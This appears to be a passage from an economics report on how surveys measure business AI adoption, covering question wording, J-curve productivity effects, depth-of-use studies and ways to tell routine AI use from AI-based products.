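One objection to the undercount case is that asking about AI use in any business function also counts lighter uses. Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, contrasts a business that needs AI to make what its customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service. He writes that both use AI, but "clearly not in the same way".

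If every firm that said yes to the old question would also say yes to the new one, the old question would have missed about four in ten of the adopters in November 2025. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms count as adopters under the old question and gain $50,000 a year each from AI, and that the new question adds 70 firms that gain $5,000 each. The average gain per adopter falls from $50,000 to about $31,500, although no firm has changed what it does.

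The wider count would still be correct despite the lower average, since the added firms were gaining their $5,000 all along. But anyone who assumed that the newly counted firms resembled the others would be misled. The dollar figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real difference between the two groups.

The old wording came closer to measuring whether firms used AI in their main work, at least when respondents read it as written, but it did not measure whether they used it to develop new products. An insurer that used AI to process claims on existing policies could correctly have answered yes. A manufacturer that used AI only in research and development might have answered no, even if it was designing a new product. The Bureau's interviewers found that R&D was one of the uses left out by respondents who first answered no. Returning to the old question would therefore exclude many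 minor uses, such as tidying emails, but also some of the work that leads to new products.

Other evidence confirms that broad counts include a lot of light use. Bick and colleagues estimate that US workers used generative AI for 5.2% of their working hours in early 2026, although 43% of them used it for their jobs.

Even so, a broad count can track changes in the economy. Bick and colleagues compared industries across 29 European countries, using Eurostat's rate of AI adoption for any purpose. Industries with an adoption rate 10 points higher had 2 to 5 points more cumulative productivity growth in periods ending in 2024. They found no significant relationship for 2015 to 2019, before most of these firms had adopted AI. They don't claim that AI caused the extra growth, and a few heavy users in each industry could account for all of it. But the result would be surprising if the broad rate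 were mostly noise.

### Wording and substance

Much of the argument over the Census rate is about how the survey question is worded. In September 2025, about 10% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. Two months later, about 17% said they used it somewhere in the business. Both figures can be right, and the 10% was an undercount only to the extent that firms misread the question or readers took it for the share of firms using AI at all.

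The workers' answers suggest that the Bureau's present question still misses adopters, and the European survey suggests the same, though less clearly. The Bureau could test this by asking a random half of the firms in one survey round its usual question and giving the other half a list like Eurostat's, with the same two-week period for both. The difference between the two rates would show how much a list adds.

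No such experiment could show how much the added uses matter. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, disputes that back-office uses are "weaker", because a large share of American work is in finance, sales and customer service. He expects AI's effect on productivity to start there. If he is right, the firms the old question left out may be among the first to benefit from AI.

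## The case that routine use should not be discounted

If Kharazian is right about the back office, the plumbing wholesaler's use of AI for emails deserves more attention than it usually gets. Two other arguments also support taking routine use seriously. The first is that light use comes before heavier use, so a firm that tidies emails with AI this year may rebuild a department around it later. The second is that ordinary uses can lead to new products. Evidence for one argument does little to support the other, because the first is about how deeply firms use AI and the second is about what they use it for.

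### Why investment can look like failure

Many firms use AI, but few have much to show for it. People who think light use is an early stage usually explain this with the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson set out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain staff, clean up its data and redesign its procedures. This work creates something of lasting value, called intangible capital, but most statistics don't count it as output, so staff seem to produce less while the firm is building it. Later, the capital helps them produce more. Because the statistics don't count it as an input either, the firm's productivity then seems to have grown more than it really has.

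For a firm whose workforce and equipment stay the same, a simplified version of the formula is

measured productivity growth = true growth − Δ*I* / *Y* + *r* × Δ*U* / *Y*

*Y* is the firm's measured output in the previous year, *I* is the value of the staff time it puts into intangible investment each year, *U* is the intangible capital it has built up, and *r* is the yearly return on that capital. Δ means the change since the year before. The formula subtracts new investment because staff who are redesigning procedures aren't doing their usual work. It adds the return on the capital because better procedures let them do more of that work afterward.

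Suppose the insurer described earlier has a measured output of $100 million a year. For three years it puts $4 million of staff time a year into rebuilding its claims department around AI. Each year's investment earns 25% a year, starting the following year, and doesn't wear out.

| Year | Staff time invested | Intangible capital at start of year | Measured output | Measured productivity growth |
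|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $100 million | – |
| 1 | $4 million | $0 | $96 million | −4.0% |
| 2 | $4 million | $4 million | $97 million | +1.0% |
| 3 | $4 million | $8 million | $98 million | +1.0% |
| 4 | $0 | $12 million | $103 million | +5.1% |
| 5 | $0 | $12 million | $103 million | 0.0% |

True productivity growth is zero in every year of this example, so everything in the last column is measurement error. Even so, the insurer makes up its lost output by the end of year 6 and is $3 million a year ahead after that. It sells the same policies throughout, so the whole gain comes from routine use. A researcher who compared it with its rivals in year 2 would probably conclude that AI had hurt it.

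But the J-curve applies only to firms that are investing. Three people at the wholesaler who paste emails into a chatbot have built almost no intangible capital, so the theory gives no reason to expect a later rise from them. A dip also does not guarantee a recovery. The insurer's year 1 figures would have been the same even if its rebuilt department had turned out to be useless.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues studied American manufacturing using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They found that AI lowered productivity and profitability in the short run and that gains came later. As part of this disruption, factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. The losses fell mainly on older businesses, and at older plants about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured ways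 of managing production.

Those results support the J-curve for firms that use AI in their core production, which is quite different from using it to tidy emails. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster if they survived, but that average excludes any firms that AI helped to ruin, so it may overstate the gains.

### Depth and profit in the S&P 500

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) followed 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 through their 10-K filings, the annual reports that US law requires of listed firms. They chose these reports because companies may not make materially false statements in them, which should discourage exaggeration about AI. They used a keyword search to find the paragraphs on AI and a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score each company from 1 to 5 for each year.

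A company scores 1 if its report shows no current use of AI and 2 if it is exploring AI or preparing for it. It scores 3, which the researchers call the pilot phase, if it uses AI in particular products or processes but doesn't stress any financial effect in the report. It scores 4 if it has AI in production and explicitly expects savings or revenue from it. It scores 5, or deep integration, if AI is embedded across the business and central to its strategy and results. For 2024, Best Buy scored 2 for training staff in AI, FedEx scored 4 and Meta scored 5.

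| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No current use (1) | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| Exploring (2) | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| Pilot phase (3) | 21.9% | 45.2% |
| Used in production (4) | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Deep integration (5) | 3.1% | 11.4% |

Half of the technology companies had reached deep integration by 2025. Outside technology and finance, the share rose from 1.0% to 5.7%, so deep use also grew quickly there, but from a very low level.

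The scores also help show whether adoption rates indicate depth of use. Across industries, the average score had a correlation of 0.76 with the old BTOS rate and 0.87 with Ramp's rate for 2025. In industries where more firms used AI, the largest companies generally used it more deeply. This gives some support to reading the adoption rate as an early sign of deeper use, although industries could keep the same ranking for years without any of them using AI much more deeply.

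Yu and colleagues then compared net profit margins (profit as a share of revenue) across the five scores. They compared each company with itself in other years and adjusted for changes that affected all companies in a given year. A stricter version adjusted for changes that affected each sector in a given year, such as a boom in software. The table shows the difference in margin, in percentage points, relative to years when a company scored 1.

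| | Other companies | Other companies, stricter version | Technology companies | Technology companies, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.7 | −1.6 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| Pilot phase | −2.7 | −1.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Used in production | +2.4 | +3.2 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Deep integration | +12.6 | +15.0 | +5.0 | +2.6 |

The researchers describe this as a J-curve, with profitability 1% to 3% lower early on and about 6% higher across all deeply integrated companies. The evidence for the later gain is stronger than the evidence for the early loss. Technology companies show no early loss. Among the others, the only statistically significant early loss is the 2.7 points in the pilot phase, and it is no longer significant in the stricter version of the analysis.

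The gain for companies in the deepest stage is probably too large to be the result of AI alone. Companies in the sample had an average margin of about 12%, so a rise of 12.6 points would roughly double a typical company's profits. Yu and colleagues count only 19 companies outside technology in that stage, and consider a simple comparison of their average margins meaningless. When companies were compared with one another rather than with themselves over time, the deeply integrated ones had slightly lower margins than those that scored 1. A few companies that did well for other reasons while taking up AI could produce much of the result. Yu and colleagues also say that their figures are correlations, and that profitable companies may simply have more money to spend on AI.

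Revenue per employee, a rough measure of productivity, gives even less support to the idea of a large payoff. Outside the technology sector, it was about 4% lower at companies exploring or piloting AI than at companies with no AI, and about the same at companies that had deeply integrated it. That looks like the dip of a J-curve followed by a return to the starting point.

A further limitation for the case about routine use is that the score mixes how deeply a company uses AI with what it uses AI for. A bank that ran all its paperwork through AI and a software company that sold AI products could both get a 5. The score also depends a good deal on what a company chooses to tell its shareholders. The payments company Fiserv already used AI for customer service, analytics and fraud prevention in 2024, but it got a 3 because its report didn't tie any of this to financial results. Apple scored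 1 in every year, including years when it was advertising AI features on its phones.

### Whether the same firms deepen

Many studies of AI adoption are cross-sections, which compare different firms at one moment. A cross-section might show many light users and a few heavy users, with the heavy users doing better. That result would be equally consistent with light users becoming heavy users over time and with the two groups being different kinds of firm that never change.

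The S&P 500 study avoids part of this problem because it follows the same companies for up to ten years. The freight broker C.H. Robinson seems to fit the pattern well, scoring 3 from 2017 to 2023 and 5 in the next two years. But the health insurer UnitedHealth scored 3 in 2016 and was still at 3 in 2025. The restaurant chain Chipotle reached 4 in 2018, fell to 1 by 2020 and stayed there until 2025, when it scored 2. Some of these falls may only reflect changes in how the annual report was written, but companies clearly don't all climb one step at a time.

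The profit figures don't track any one company from the pilot phase to deep integration either. The estimate for each of these phases comes from companies that moved into or out of it. In 2025, about four times as many companies were in the pilot phase as in deep integration, so most of the companies used to estimate the dip had never had the later rise. A better test would follow every company that began in the pilot phase in, say, 2020, including those that gave up.

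Interviews can show what deepening involves inside a firm. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech summary of the study, the interviewers recorded nearly 300 uses of AI. The most valuable tended to be those for which a company had changed the most, by creating new roles, redesigning how it approved work or rebuilding a department. Uses that fitted into the working day without changing it, such as help with presentations or quick questions about data, were easy to introduce but brought little benefit.

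An operations director at a hotel services firm explained that an individual has no authority to change how the work is done. If that is typical, light use won't turn into deep use just because more people get better at using chatbots; a manager has to decide to reorganise the work. Castellacci's typology similarly suggests that a firm needs more than a subscription to move beyond buying standard AI. According to Castellacci, a firm needs organisational capacity and knowledge of its own field to find new applications for AI, and specialist staff and computing infrastructure to build its own systems.

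Some of the companies tried to go further and had to pull back. One law firm's central team built automations that the lawyers hardly used, which people there called "zombie" apps. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an account of the same study in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes companies that built working automation and then shelved it, or went back to doing the job manually, because staff objected or the new system divided the work unevenly.

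Checking AI's work was the most common obstacle. Interviewees mentioned having too much AI output to review 49 times, employee resistance 43 times, the need for expert checks and testing 42 times, and regulation only four times. AI Founders, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that around 55% of the uses had raised output or quality and about 19% had not yet produced any business value. In roughly a quarter of that 19%, checking had used up the time that AI saved. The time spent checking fits the early part of a J-curve if the companies are learning to check more efficiently, but the burden could be permanent if more AI simply means more to check.

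These companies are all Anthropic customers, so firms that gave up on AI altogether would not be among them. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make them representative. Causation could also run from value to reorganisation, because a sensible manager would reorganise a department only for a use that already looked promising. The study is a snapshot, so it can't show how many companies went from scattered use to reorganised work, or whether those that reorganised had ever gone through a period of scattered use.

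Anthropic has a detailed record of its own deepening use of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. As the agents spread, the company wrote more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they took up new tools, which is better evidence than a comparison between keen and reluctant employees would be. Human attention was again the limit, since even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

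Any company already does sales and contracts, so Anthropic's experience is evidence that routine use can become very deep and raise output. But Anthropic builds the models, employs many of the people who understand them best and has an obvious interest in the result. A plumbing wholesaler could take much longer to use AI this way, or never start.

A slow start may also be deliberate. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on new technologies that might cause serious damage. In that model, when the likelihood of damage is unknown, it is best to adopt gradually, because everyone can learn from early uses while a disaster would still be limited. Adoption then speeds up if no disaster occurs. The model concerns damage to industries across a whole economy, but a hospital that uses AI to draft letters before using it for diagnosis follows similar reasoning.

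### New products from ordinary uses

The argument about new products is that routine use and product use are less distinct than they look, because better routine work can change what a firm is able to sell. This argument doesn't depend on firms deepening their use of AI.

Castellacci gives the example of KPMG, a professional services firm. In 2025 it applied an assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone to 200,000 pages of its own records on past software migrations, the projects in which it moves clients from one system to another. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around 90 minutes a day. KPMG didn't train a model, and it was already selling migrations. But no competitor can buy the same capability, because it depends on KPMG's archive. A survey limited to new products would probably have missed this use of AI.

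He also thinks that much of what AI now produces is process and organisational innovation, which statistics designed around new products record poorly. If so, a low count of new AI products would partly reflect what statisticians are used to counting. His claim is cautious, and KPMG is a single case that a business organisation chose to publish, so it shows what is possible but not how common it is.

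Routine use in research and development can also lead to new products. Suppose a drug company uses AI only to search old laboratory notes. This would ordinarily count as routine, since the company did the same searches before and sells the same drugs. If the searches lead chemists to a promising compound, a new drug may reach patients ten years later. A survey taken today would record a routine use, and one in ten years might record the new drug without mentioning AI.

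The time between routine work and new goods is much shorter in online retail. Barwick and colleagues (2026) studied AI use on a Chinese e-commerce platform and found increases of 51.6% in sales and 47.0% in orders, along with faster renewal of product lines. If both figures describe the same sellers, the average order value grew by only about 3%, so nearly all the extra revenue came from more orders.

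Their study combines a matched comparison with an instrument. Matching pairs AI users with similar non-users, so that a large, busy shop isn't compared with a small, quiet one. It can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as a more ambitious owner. A good instrument can. It must be something that makes some sellers more likely to use AI but doesn't affect their sales in any other way. No test can fully confirm that it has no other effect on sales, so researchers always have to rely partly on judgment.

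Faster renewal of product lines is the most important result here, but a new listing may not be a new product. Imagine a shop that lists 200 phone cases and replaces 60 of those listings in a year. Thirty of the new listings are old items with new titles and pictures. Another 25 are for cases from a wholesaler's catalogue that dozens of other shops already sell. For the last 5, the owner used AI to read customer reviews, noticed that people wanted a case with a longer strap, and had a factory make one.

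This shop has renewed 30% of its range if we count listings, 15% if we count only goods that its customers could not have bought from it before, and 2.5% if we count only goods that nobody sold before. The Oslo Manual, the international guide to measuring innovation, separates what is new to the firm from what is new to the market, and the 25 catalogue items are at best new to the firm. Faster renewal is therefore good evidence that AI helps sellers change what they offer, but researchers would need to look at the goods themselves to show that any are new to the market.

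Some of the large rise in sales may also have come at the expense of other sellers, since a shop with better listings can take orders that a competitor on the same platform would have had. Suppose 10 of 100 equal sellers use AI and their sales rise by 51.6%, while shoppers' total spending stays the same. The other 90 sellers would then lose nearly 6% of their sales on average, though customers might still gain from finding what they want more easily. Comparing users of AI with non-users would also exaggerate the benefit to the users, because the non-users' losses would widen the gap.

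### When new uses become ordinary

Imitation complicates both arguments, because Castellacci counts a use as new only until competitors copy it. The first firm to use a language model to check contracts for small landlords would have a new application. A rival that launched the same service two years later would count only as an adopter, even though both firms sell a product that depends on AI. His distinction is based on novelty in the market, so it doesn't match the distinction between routine use and product use.

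Competitors can probably copy an AI product quickly when its main ingredient is a model that anyone can rent. The contract-checking firm has no archive like KPMG's, and a larger company could add the same feature to software that landlords already have. The firm would still be using AI as deeply and for the same purpose, but it could no longer charge much for the product. A firm can therefore move from light use to a new product and lose its advantage as soon as a competitor updates its software. This is a serious objection to expecting high profits from deeper use, even if the J-curve describes every firm perfectly.

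Imitation also makes a count of new applications hard to interpret. If firms invent *c* new applications a year and each stays ahead of its imitators for *T* years on average, then at any moment there are about

*c* × *T*

applications that are still new to their market. With 100 inventions a year and a lead of three years, a survey would find about 300 of them. If imitators became faster and the lead fell to one year, it would find about 100. The economy would look two-thirds less inventive although firms were inventing exactly as much as before, and customers would be getting the benefit of each invention sooner.

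Widespread routine use of AI could mean either that firms lack ideas or that good ideas spread fast. Most Iowa farmers eventually planted hybrid corn, just as their neighbours did, and it still gave them bigger harvests. Routine uses of AI could also be valuable if each one saves enough work, but for most firms those savings have not yet been measured.

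## How to tell a routine use from a new product

Researchers have to sort real uses of AI into routine uses and new products before they can compare what the two are worth. The plumbing wholesaler and the contract-checking firm are easy to sort because they are invented extremes. Real uses are often harder, and a statistical agency needs a rule that thousands of survey respondents will apply in roughly the same way.

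### The Oslo Manual's definitions

Agencies already have such rules for innovation in general, set out in the *Oslo Manual 2018*, which the OECD publishes with Eurostat. A product innovation is a new or improved good or service that the firm has put on the market and that "differs significantly from the firm's previous goods or services". A business process innovation is a new or improved way of carrying out one or more business functions. It must also differ significantly from what the firm did before, and the firm must be using it.

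The manual groups business functions under six headings: production, distribution and logistics, marketing and sales, information and communication systems, administration and management, and product and process development.

Both definitions compare a firm with its own past, so imitation counts as innovation. A dentist who starts offering a scan that every other dentist in town has offered for years has made a product innovation. Novelty is a separate matter, since an innovation may be new only to the firm, new to its market or new to the world. Markets can be local, so if a dentist is the first in a small town to offer the scan, it is new to that market even if dentists in the nearest city have offered it for a decade. The OECD therefore wants novelty to be interpreted together with the area a firm serves.

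The word "significantly" rules out bug fixes, seasonal fashions and a change of color. It also rules out a wholesaler's new variety of fruit, unless the wholesaler has to change its operations substantially to sell it. Beyond such clear cases, the OECD concedes that the boundary is "unavoidably subjective". The same improvement to an online service might be minor for a large company that does a lot of research but significant for a small one that does little.

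These definitions mostly fit the distinction between routine use and product use. If AI helped a firm create a product innovation, that is a product use. The main mismatch is in timing, because an innovation happens once, when the firm introduces it, but the firm may keep using AI in the same product for years.

### Castellacci's typology

Castellacci classifies each application of AI by four features. The first two are whether the application is new to the market or only to the firm, and whether the firm built the system or bought it. These two features give four types, shown here with his hypothetical examples.

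| | New only to the firm | New to the market |
|---|---|---|
| **Built in-house** | **Internalisation.** A hospital runs a language model on its own computers to summarize patients' notes, because the records may not leave the premises. | **AI innovation.** A maritime software firm trains its own model on data from ships' sensors and sells a maintenance service based on it. |
| **Bought** | **Adoption.** A law firm subscribes to a standard tool that flags unusual clauses in contracts. | **Co-invention.** An insurance broker combines commercial language models into a new service that sorts claims, and sells it to clients. |

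The third feature is the firm's objective, which can be efficiency (doing existing work better or more cheaply), market (serving customers or winning more of them) or search (looking for new knowledge and innovations). The fourth is the technology, which can be analytical (predicting or scoring from structured data), perceptual (interpreting images, sound or sensor readings) or generative. The four types, three objectives and three technologies make 36 possible combinations. The wholesaler's emails are generative adoption for efficiency, and the contract-checking service was generative co-invention for the market when it was new.

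Castellacci uses "innovation" only for applications that are new to the market, a narrower definition than the Oslo Manual's. If an insurer rebuilt its claims department around a purchased AI system after its rivals had done the same, the change would be a business process innovation under the manual's definition, but Castellacci would call it adoption.

The four types don't separate routine use from product use, as the contract-checking firm's imitator showed. The objective separates them better, but "market" covers anything aimed at customers. A shop that uses AI to write advertisements for the kettles it already sells has a market objective, but its use is routine.

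Even deciding whether an AI system was "built" or "bought" can be difficult. Natural England, a British conservation agency, trained standard open-source models on its own aerial photographs to map drainage channels in peat. US Citizenship and Immigration Services combined open-source components, partly trained on its own material, into a service that checks applicants' photographs. Castellacci counts the peat map as bought and the photo checker as built, because the immigration agency runs its system while the conservation agency mainly contributed the photographs and the mapping task. This rule is defensible, but few survey respondents would arrive at it on their own.

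### What researchers record now

Of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci reviewed, 35 examine the adoption of AI and nine examine its invention. None records whether a use is new to the firm or new to its market.

Four of the studies recorded the purpose of the AI, each in a different way. One American study recorded six motives for adopting it, and another recorded common uses such as marketing automation. A Spanish study treated AI as a method of invention. The fourth, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, used French data to estimate the effects of seven uses separately, and is the only one of the four to compare uses. Several other studies recorded the business functions in which firms used AI, but Castellacci does not count a function as an objective.

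His review of data sources suggests that the gap has lasted because surveys about AI don't ask about novelty, while innovation surveys ask about novelty and objectives but not for AI in particular.

Castellacci had to work around the same gap when he classified the US government's inventory of AI applications. The inventory has no field for objectives, so he inferred them from the topic under which an agency had filed each application. For example, he classified everything under "Health and Medical" as efficiency and everything under "Science" as search. Staff at the Social Security Administration use one tool to sort comments from the public, but he gave it a market objective because the agency had filed it under service delivery.

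### Three hard cases

KPMG's migration assistant is a good test of these definitions. The World Economic Forum's *Proof over Promise* (2026) reports that, besides making fewer coding errors, KPMG finished projects 18% faster with the assistant. (These are results from a showcase whose applicants chose to enter, as the Forum points out.)

KPMG was already selling migrations, so the use looks routine, but a client whose twelve-month project ends about two months early, with fewer mistakes, has arguably bought a better service. The OECD recognizes that improving a process can also improve the product, because a firm often produces and delivers a service at the same moment as the customer consumes it. KPMG has a product use if the improvement is substantial for its clients, and only they could really settle that.

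Its novelty is uncertain too. In Castellacci's account, the assistant draws on KPMG's own records, and the work lay in choosing which of three million documents to give it. The World Economic Forum's *From Potential to Performance* (2026) instead describes training on "200,000 SAP documents". If SAP could supply those documents to any customer, a competitor could build much the same assistant. Castellacci presents the case as hard to classify and does not assign it to any of his types.

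The two sets of definitions conflict on off-the-shelf customer chatbots. Suppose a shop that sells kettles buys a standard chatbot to answer customers' questions. The Oslo Manual places help desks under marketing and sales, so the chatbot is at most a business process innovation. Castellacci treats standard customer-facing AI as adoption with a market objective, and lists the result as a product innovation that is new to the firm.

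The manual's answer is better for this purpose, because the shop's customers are paying for kettles. But if a company that answers calls for other businesses bought the same chatbot and offered it to them as a new service, that would be a product use. Castellacci's nearest real example, a Social Security Administration bot that answers questions in English and Spanish on the agency's national telephone line, falls between a routine use and a product use. The agency sells nothing, but answering the public is arguably part of the service it exists to provide.

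In the last case, designers in a toy company's product development team use a chatbot to write up meetings and answer suppliers. Castellacci's search objective covers AI used in innovation projects, so this could count as search even though the tool does the same work it would do in the accounts department. The OECD is more careful, accepting that a new method of developing products can be a process innovation but warning that new products may never follow.

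On another afternoon, the same designers ask the same chatbot for 300 toy ideas, and one of the toys eventually goes on sale. This is a product use, but as with the drug company's search of its old notes, a survey taken that week would have missed it, because the subscription, the team and the business function have not changed.

### Why business function is a poor guide to purpose

Surveys such as the BTOS supplement record the functions in which a firm uses AI, but the same function can include both routine uses and work on new products. This applies even to functions that seem to suggest one purpose, such as accounting for routine work or research and development for new products.

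| Function in which the firm uses AI | Routine use | Product use |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | A shop's chatbot answers questions about kettles. | A call-answering company offers its clients a chatbot as a new service. |
| Accounting | A builder's office sorts its invoices. | A bookkeeping firm launches an instant invoice-sorting service. |
| Product development | Designers tidy their meeting notes. | Designers develop a toy from a chatbot's suggestion. |

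Accounting is what the bookkeeping firm produces, so it might tick either "accounting" or "production". Two such firms could do the same thing and give different answers.

If product uses are rare, even a business function that contains most of them can contain far more routine uses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 adopters have a product use, and 40 of those 50 report using AI in research and development. If 16% of the other 950 adopters also report it, because their researchers draft emails with a chatbot, that adds 152 firms. Only 40 of the 192 firms reporting AI use in research and development, or about a fifth, then have a product use. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever routine use is common in every department.

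### A ladder for measuring depth

The World Bank's Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey comes closest to a full measure of depth, though it covers technology in general. Cirera, Comin and Cruz (2025) analyze its data from 21,055 workplaces in 15 countries, collected between 2019 and 2023, in *Technology Sophistication Across Establishments*. The survey covers formal firms with five or more employees (World Bank, *The Firm Adoption of Technology (FAT) Survey*).

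The survey covers seven functions that every business has and 56 that are specific to a sector. Experts ranked the technologies available for each function, 305 in total, from simplest to most advanced. For business administration, the ranking runs from handwritten records through spreadsheets, mobile apps and specialized software to enterprise resource planning (ERP), which links finance, staff and other records in one system. Interviewers ask about each technology in turn, without reading out the whole list first, and then ask which one the business uses most.

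This gives two scores for each function, one for the most advanced technology present and one for the most used. If a technology is on rung *r* of a ladder whose top rung is *R*, its score is

score = 1 + 4 × (*r* − 1) / (*R* − 1)

The bottom rung always scores 1 and the top rung 5, however many rungs there are. A workplace's overall score is the simple average across its functions.

Two invented furniture makers, scored on three functions, serve as an example. The marketing ladder runs from face-to-face conversations through online chats, customer surveys and customer-management software to AI or big-data analytics. The first four of the six rungs on the ladder for fabrication (making the furniture) are manual work, machines run by operators, machines run by computers, and robots.

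| Function | Oak & Son: most advanced | Oak & Son: most used | Pine Ltd: most advanced and most used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business administration | ERP: 5 | Spreadsheets: 2 | Specialized software: 4 |
| Marketing | AI analytics: 5 | Face-to-face: 1 | Customer-management software: 4 |
| Fabrication | Robots: 3.4 | Operator-run machines: 1.8 | Computer-run machines: 2.6 |
| **Average** | **4.5** | **1.6** | **3.5** |

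The sum for Oak & Son's robots, which are on the fourth of six rungs, is 1 + 4 × 3/5 = 3.4. An ordinary survey would count Oak & Son as an AI adopter and Pine Ltd as a non-adopter, even though Pine does most of its daily work with considerably more advanced technology.

Real workplaces often resemble Oak & Son. Cirera and colleagues found that in 62% of cases where a workplace used several technologies for a function, the one it used most was less advanced than the best one it had. Workplaces that had owned an advanced technology for years were about as likely to have this gap as recent buyers, so it was not just a passing stage. Productivity was more closely associated with the most used technology than with the most advanced one, although the survey can't show which causes which. These findings concern technology in general, but they are a reason to doubt that firms will use AI heavily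 just because they have had it for a while.

An agency would need to adapt these ladders before using them for AI. The marketing ladder has a rung for AI, but the business administration ladder has none for a chatbot, and fieldwork ended in 2023. Recording only the "most used" method can also miss substantial AI use. If AI took over 40% of a firm's marketing work and face-to-face conversations still accounted for 60%, the score would stay at 1. An AI version would do better to ask roughly what share of the work in each function involves AI.

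The index also cannot identify a product use. Oak & Son's analytics would score 5 whether the firm used them to advertise its old chairs or to design a new one. The contract-checking firm might keep its accounts in a spreadsheet and find its customers by talking to landlords. It would then score 2 for business administration and 1 for marketing, even though its customers pay for work done by AI.

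### Questions that would separate the two uses

Innovation surveys offer a better model for measuring purpose, because they ask about revenue. The OECD recommends asking firms to divide a year's sales among products new to the market, products new only to the firm, and products that have changed little or not at all. The first two groups cover products introduced during the survey's observation period, ideally three years. A short set of questions could build on this:

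1. What share of last year's revenue came from products introduced or significantly improved in the past three years? How much of that came from products that were new to your market when you launched them?
2. What share of last year's revenue came from recent products that would not exist without AI?
3. For the largest of these, does AI do some of the work whenever a customer uses the product, or did you use AI only to develop it?
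4. What share of last year's revenue came from products of any age that would stop working if their AI were switched off?

A firm that uses AI but answers zero to questions 2 and 4 probably has only routine uses. But it could have used AI to improve a product that would have existed anyway, so a thorough survey would include a separate question about major improvements.

Suppose the textbook publisher described earlier has revenue of $10 million. Recent products bring in $3 million, including $600,000 from an AI tutor that was new to the market and $400,000 from audiobooks read by a synthetic voice, which other publishers already sold. Its answer is 30% to question 1 and 10% to question 2. If the publisher could have afforded a human narrator, it would have made the audiobooks without AI, and its answer to question 2 falls to 6%.

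The most obvious worry is whether respondents could answer. Nearly 14% of BTOS respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, and far more would struggle to divide up its revenue. The OECD suggests offering ranges, such as "more than 0% to less than 5%", but these lose information where most answers are likely to fall. If 80 out of 100 equal-sized firms chose zero and 20 chose that range, the true average could be anything from just above zero to just under 1%. It would help to send the questions to someone who knows the firm's products and sales, instead of whoever usually fills in government forms.

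People also have to imagine a different past to judge whether a product "would not exist without AI". A drug company can't be sure that its chemists would have missed a compound without AI. Question 4 is easier to answer, because the contract-checking firm knows what would happen if its language model went down. But a survey needs both questions, because question 4 misses the drug, which still works when the AI is switched off.

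Exaggeration is harder to fix. Managers may like to describe an ordinary update as an AI product, and using the word "AI" in a question encourages this. Cirera and colleagues faced a similar problem, so their interviewers asked about "methods" and "processes" and avoided the word "technology". An agency surveying AI use can't avoid the word "AI" entirely, but it can ask for the revenue from new products before mentioning AI, as in question 1. It could also ask respondents to name the product and then look it up.

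Calling some firms back would show how stable their answers are. In a pilot in Kenya, interviewers questioned 100 workplaces a second time. When a workplace reported a technology in the second interview, it had also reported it in the first about 81% of the time. That was for a simple question about whether a technology was present, and revenue estimates would probably vary more.

Even an honest answer can overstate the gain. The OECD warns that respondents notice the benefits of an innovation more readily than its side effects, such as lower sales of older products. If $400,000 of the AI tutor's $600,000 revenue came from schools that previously spent that money on the publisher's workbooks, the tutor added only $200,000 to total sales.

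Finally, products stop being new, partly because other firms imitate them and partly because of the three-year window. If the contract-checking firm launched its only product in January 2024, its answer to question 2 would be 100% for 2024, 2025 and 2026, then zero for 2027, even if it still sold the same service to the same landlords. Its answer to question 4 would stay at 100%, which is the main reason for that question to include products of any age.

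Question 1 asks whether a product was new to the market at its launch, so a later copy doesn't change the correct answer. Respondents still have to remember what competitors were selling then. Everything a new firm sells is new to it, so the OECD suggests comparing new firms' products with what is already on the market and publishing their results separately. Industries also replace their products at very different speeds, so a high share of revenue from recent products may mean only that the industry's products don't last long.

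Adding these questions to an existing innovation survey would probably cost the least, since firms already report their sales from new products there. The BTOS would suit them less well because it asks about the past two weeks, and these questions cover three years of product launches.

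## How deeply adopting firms use AI

Firms can count the departments that use AI far more easily than they can estimate the revenue that depends on it, so several large surveys in 2025 and 2026 measured depth of use by functions, tasks, hours or staff. Most adopters in these surveys appear to use AI for a small part of their work, although the meaning of "small" differs between surveys.

### Functions and tasks at American firms

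The most detailed official US figures come from the AI supplement to the BTOS, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those the Census Bureau approached. Weighting can make the respondents resemble the country's firms in size and industry, but it can't correct for any difference in enthusiasm for AI between firms that answered and firms that didn't.

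Of the 18% of firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list. The other 43%, or about 8% of all US firms, used it in four or more. Adopters most often used AI in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%), and least often in production, distribution and sourcing.

A count of functions is a rough measure of depth because it records only whether a firm uses AI in each function, just as the adoption rate records only whether each firm uses AI at all. A firm that asked a chatbot one question in each of five functions would rank above one that ran its whole customer service on AI. The list of functions also suits large firms better than small ones. At a business with four employees, one person may handle marketing, hiring and the accounts without thinking of them as separate functions.

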